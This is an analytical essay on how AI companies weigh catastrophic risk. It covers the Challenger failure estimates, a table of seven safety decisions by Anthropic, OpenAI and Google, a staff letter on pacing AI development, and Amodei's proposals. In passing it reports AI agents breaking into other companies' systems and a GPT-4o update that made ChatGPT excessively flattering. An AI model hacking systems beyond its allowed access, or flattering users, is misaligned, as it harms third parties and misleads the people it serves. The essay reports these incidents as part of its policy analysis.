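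When a company treats catastrophe as a gamble, comparing itself with rivals can make it willing to take more risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. A high estimate of the total risk can also make each addition seem trivial. An executive who expects a 25% chance of disaster anyway may see a model that adds 0.1 percentage points as negligible, but if the disaster is extinction, that addition amounts to about eight million expected deaths.

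Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest another way framing could affect risk-taking, since the students in them took more risk when the options were described as losses. An executive who sees stopping as a certain loss, because a worse company or an authoritarian state would take the lead, may find the gamble of continuing more attractive than one who sees stopping as keeping the world as it is. Nobody has tested this on people who run AI companies.

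Describing the risk as a gamble can also keep staff alert. An engineer who believes that a mistake could kill everyone has a strong reason to recheck a reassuring result. But Jacob Coxon's belief that his employers were gambling led him to resign. His resignation may be good for public debate, but it removes a worried person from the company. If enough worried people leave, the remaining staff will, on average, be more willing to take risks.

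### The Challenger estimates

People in one organisation can disagree widely about the same risk, as they did at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones.

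If the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight had been 1 in 100,000, as NASA management estimated, NASA could have launched every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one shuttle. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68. That is close to what the most worried engineers had estimated, and more than 1,000 times management's estimate.

Feynman also found that NASA's standards had gradually slipped. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Because those shuttles came back, managers treated the erosion as acceptable. They claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had burned only a third of the way through a seal. Feynman replied that the seals weren't supposed to burn at all, so any erosion meant they had already failed to work as designed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the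 "normalization of deviance". She concluded that most of the people involved had followed the rules and hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a series of harmless releases as proof that its safeguards work. The comparison is imperfect, though, because NASA's managers gave the reassuring numbers, while Anthropic's chief executive has given one of the highest public estimates of the risk and the reassurance is in the company's formal reports. Feynman couldn't tell whether NASA's managers believed their figure or wanted to protect their funding. Anthropic's leaders can hardly be unaware of the danger, so if they take too much risk, it probably won't be because they don't know what their engineers fear.

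### Seven decisions with a public record

Public records make it possible to compare what companies promised with what they did.

| Decision | Stated limit | What the company did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security against insiders, May 2025 | The standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It also excluded other sophisticated insiders and all those a state had compromised | Model theft was not the main route to the dangers covered |
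| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic training make biological weapons | It applied them without establishing that the model had reached that level | It could no longer rule this out |
| Anthropic, contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | Filters for the public; access controls and monitoring for trusted users | It left filters and logging off for contractors | Someone had used a setting meant for internal work |
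| Anthropic, new biological and chemical weapons, May 2026 | A threshold at AI that could "significantly help" attackers | It raised the threshold to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | The new wording follows the danger more closely |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No formal limit on flattery | It released the update despite some testers' unease, then withdrew it within days | Test scores and user trials had looked good |
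| OpenAI, training pause, summer 2026 | A halt was mandatory only for Critical models | It paused some training before classifying any model as Critical | Its agents had broken into other companies' systems |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A public promise to report on models' abilities and risks | It let the public use the model about three weeks before publishing a model card | The release was "experimental" |

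These cases can show only whether a decision is consistent with a mechanism by which framing affects risk-taking, not that framing caused the decision. The companies were also responding to rivals, deadlines, accidents and new evidence, and several used both framings at the time. The cases also include only decisions that companies disclosed or outsiders noticed, so they aren't a fair sample.

Anthropic made two decisions in May 2025, eight days apart, that went in opposite directions. On 14 May it narrowed the list of attackers its security standard had to stop. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request) was more likely to lead to this than theft, which few employees would be able to carry out anyway.

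That argument about likelihood is reasonable, but a single thief could publish a stolen model and nobody could take it back. Anthropic released Opus 4 under the narrowed standard on 22 May. It had loosened a requirement just before having to meet it, which fits the idea of drifting limits. But it also applied the standard before it was sure it had to, and so accepted less risk than its own rule strictly allowed. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

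The filter gap was a mistake, so it is weak evidence of how much risk Anthropic is willing to take. But it does show that a company can take more risk than it realizes. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models, and most could have open-ended conversations with them. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no process that could stop even low-skilled attackers. Anthropic's policy allowed looser filters for trusted users if the company controlled access and monitored use. In this case, the vetting was weak, and the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording flagged conversations for review.

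Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They couldn't be sure the search had caught everything, but the harm was probably small or zero. More worryingly, Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps it doesn't know about, and it retroactively raised its February risk rating.

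The change to Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the clearest example of drift. In August 2026 the company said its models might give significant help to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold, though they arguably would have met the old one. Anthropic has a fair point that the old wording, "significantly help," is vague, and it still promises protections for these uses. But it changed the threshold less than three months before reporting that its models might give such help.

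Stricter limits can also prevent useful research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked all work on toxins would block research like this, while sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A company may therefore loosen a biology filter because it has weighed the benefits honestly, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether that was the reason or whether it gave in to commercial pressure.

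OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made ChatGPT excessively flattering, is the best-documented case of a company treating a passed test as permission to launch, though it did not involve catastrophic risk. Some expert testers had sensed that something was off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because its measurements and trials with users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a launch even when test results were positive.

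The word "experimental" also made early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro sound like part of Google's testing, although members of the public were already using the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its promise. In a later technical report, Google said the model had not reached a critical capability level but had set off an early warning for cyberattacks. That warning is triggered before the level of real concern, so releasing the model may well have been justified, but outsiders couldn't check that at the time.

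OpenAI paused training after an accident rather than a failed test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also hacked Modal Labs. Sam Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He had been warning about superhuman AI since 2015, so the incident seems to have affected OpenAI's willingness to take risks more than his years of describing the danger.

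### The staff letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei and staff from OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

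Frontier AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They wanted the tools to work if somebody later decided to use them.

OpenAI also responded as a company, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It said that the world might need to slow AI development "at some point" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. It did not commit to any particular speed or limit.

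Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. This may be too pessimistic. A company that fears catastrophe might rather slow down than win, as long as it knew its rivals were slowing too. Its main problem would then be trusting its rivals, and independent inspection could help with that. Inspection alone wouldn't stop a company that wanted to race ahead even if the others slowed down, so restraining it would take a rule with penalties.

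### Amodei's proposals and what companies will do alone

Six weeks after the staff letter, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. He wrote that current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight about alignment, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

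His plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. It is the least demanding of the three, but the other two depend on it, since companies can't trust an agreement that nobody can verify.

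In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A leader has less to lose from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. A slowdown could still be right, but the leader's advantage is a good reason for someone else to set the pace.

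In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the gamble framing more directly than he had before. He wrote that people sometimes imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He considered this fundamentally wrong because developers and governments can change the odds and, with the right choices, make the risks "very small".

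Amodei is right that the odds of catastrophe aren't fixed, but a company that can improve the odds is still gambling. A poker player's decisions also change the odds, and the player can still lose everything they bet. If good choices cut the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 5%, that would be an enormous achievement, but everyone else would still have to bear the remaining 5% risk. Amodei doesn't give a number for "very small".

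*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

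Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei, the company's CEO, said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. Outsiders can't easily tell when the training would otherwise have started, though evaluators with enough access might be able to.

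Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research to improve later models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) also notes this gap. Anthropic is therefore accepting less than a quarter of the delay it thinks everyone should face. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition adds to the risk the company is willing to take.

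Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He would therefore continue until he was convinced that safety was impossible, whereas a high-assurance safety case requires a company to show that its system is safe before it continues. The long period Holden Karnofsky described, in which a company can prove neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, falls between those two points. Anthropic's willingness to take risks is clearest in that period, because it has chosen to keep building, somewhat more slowly.
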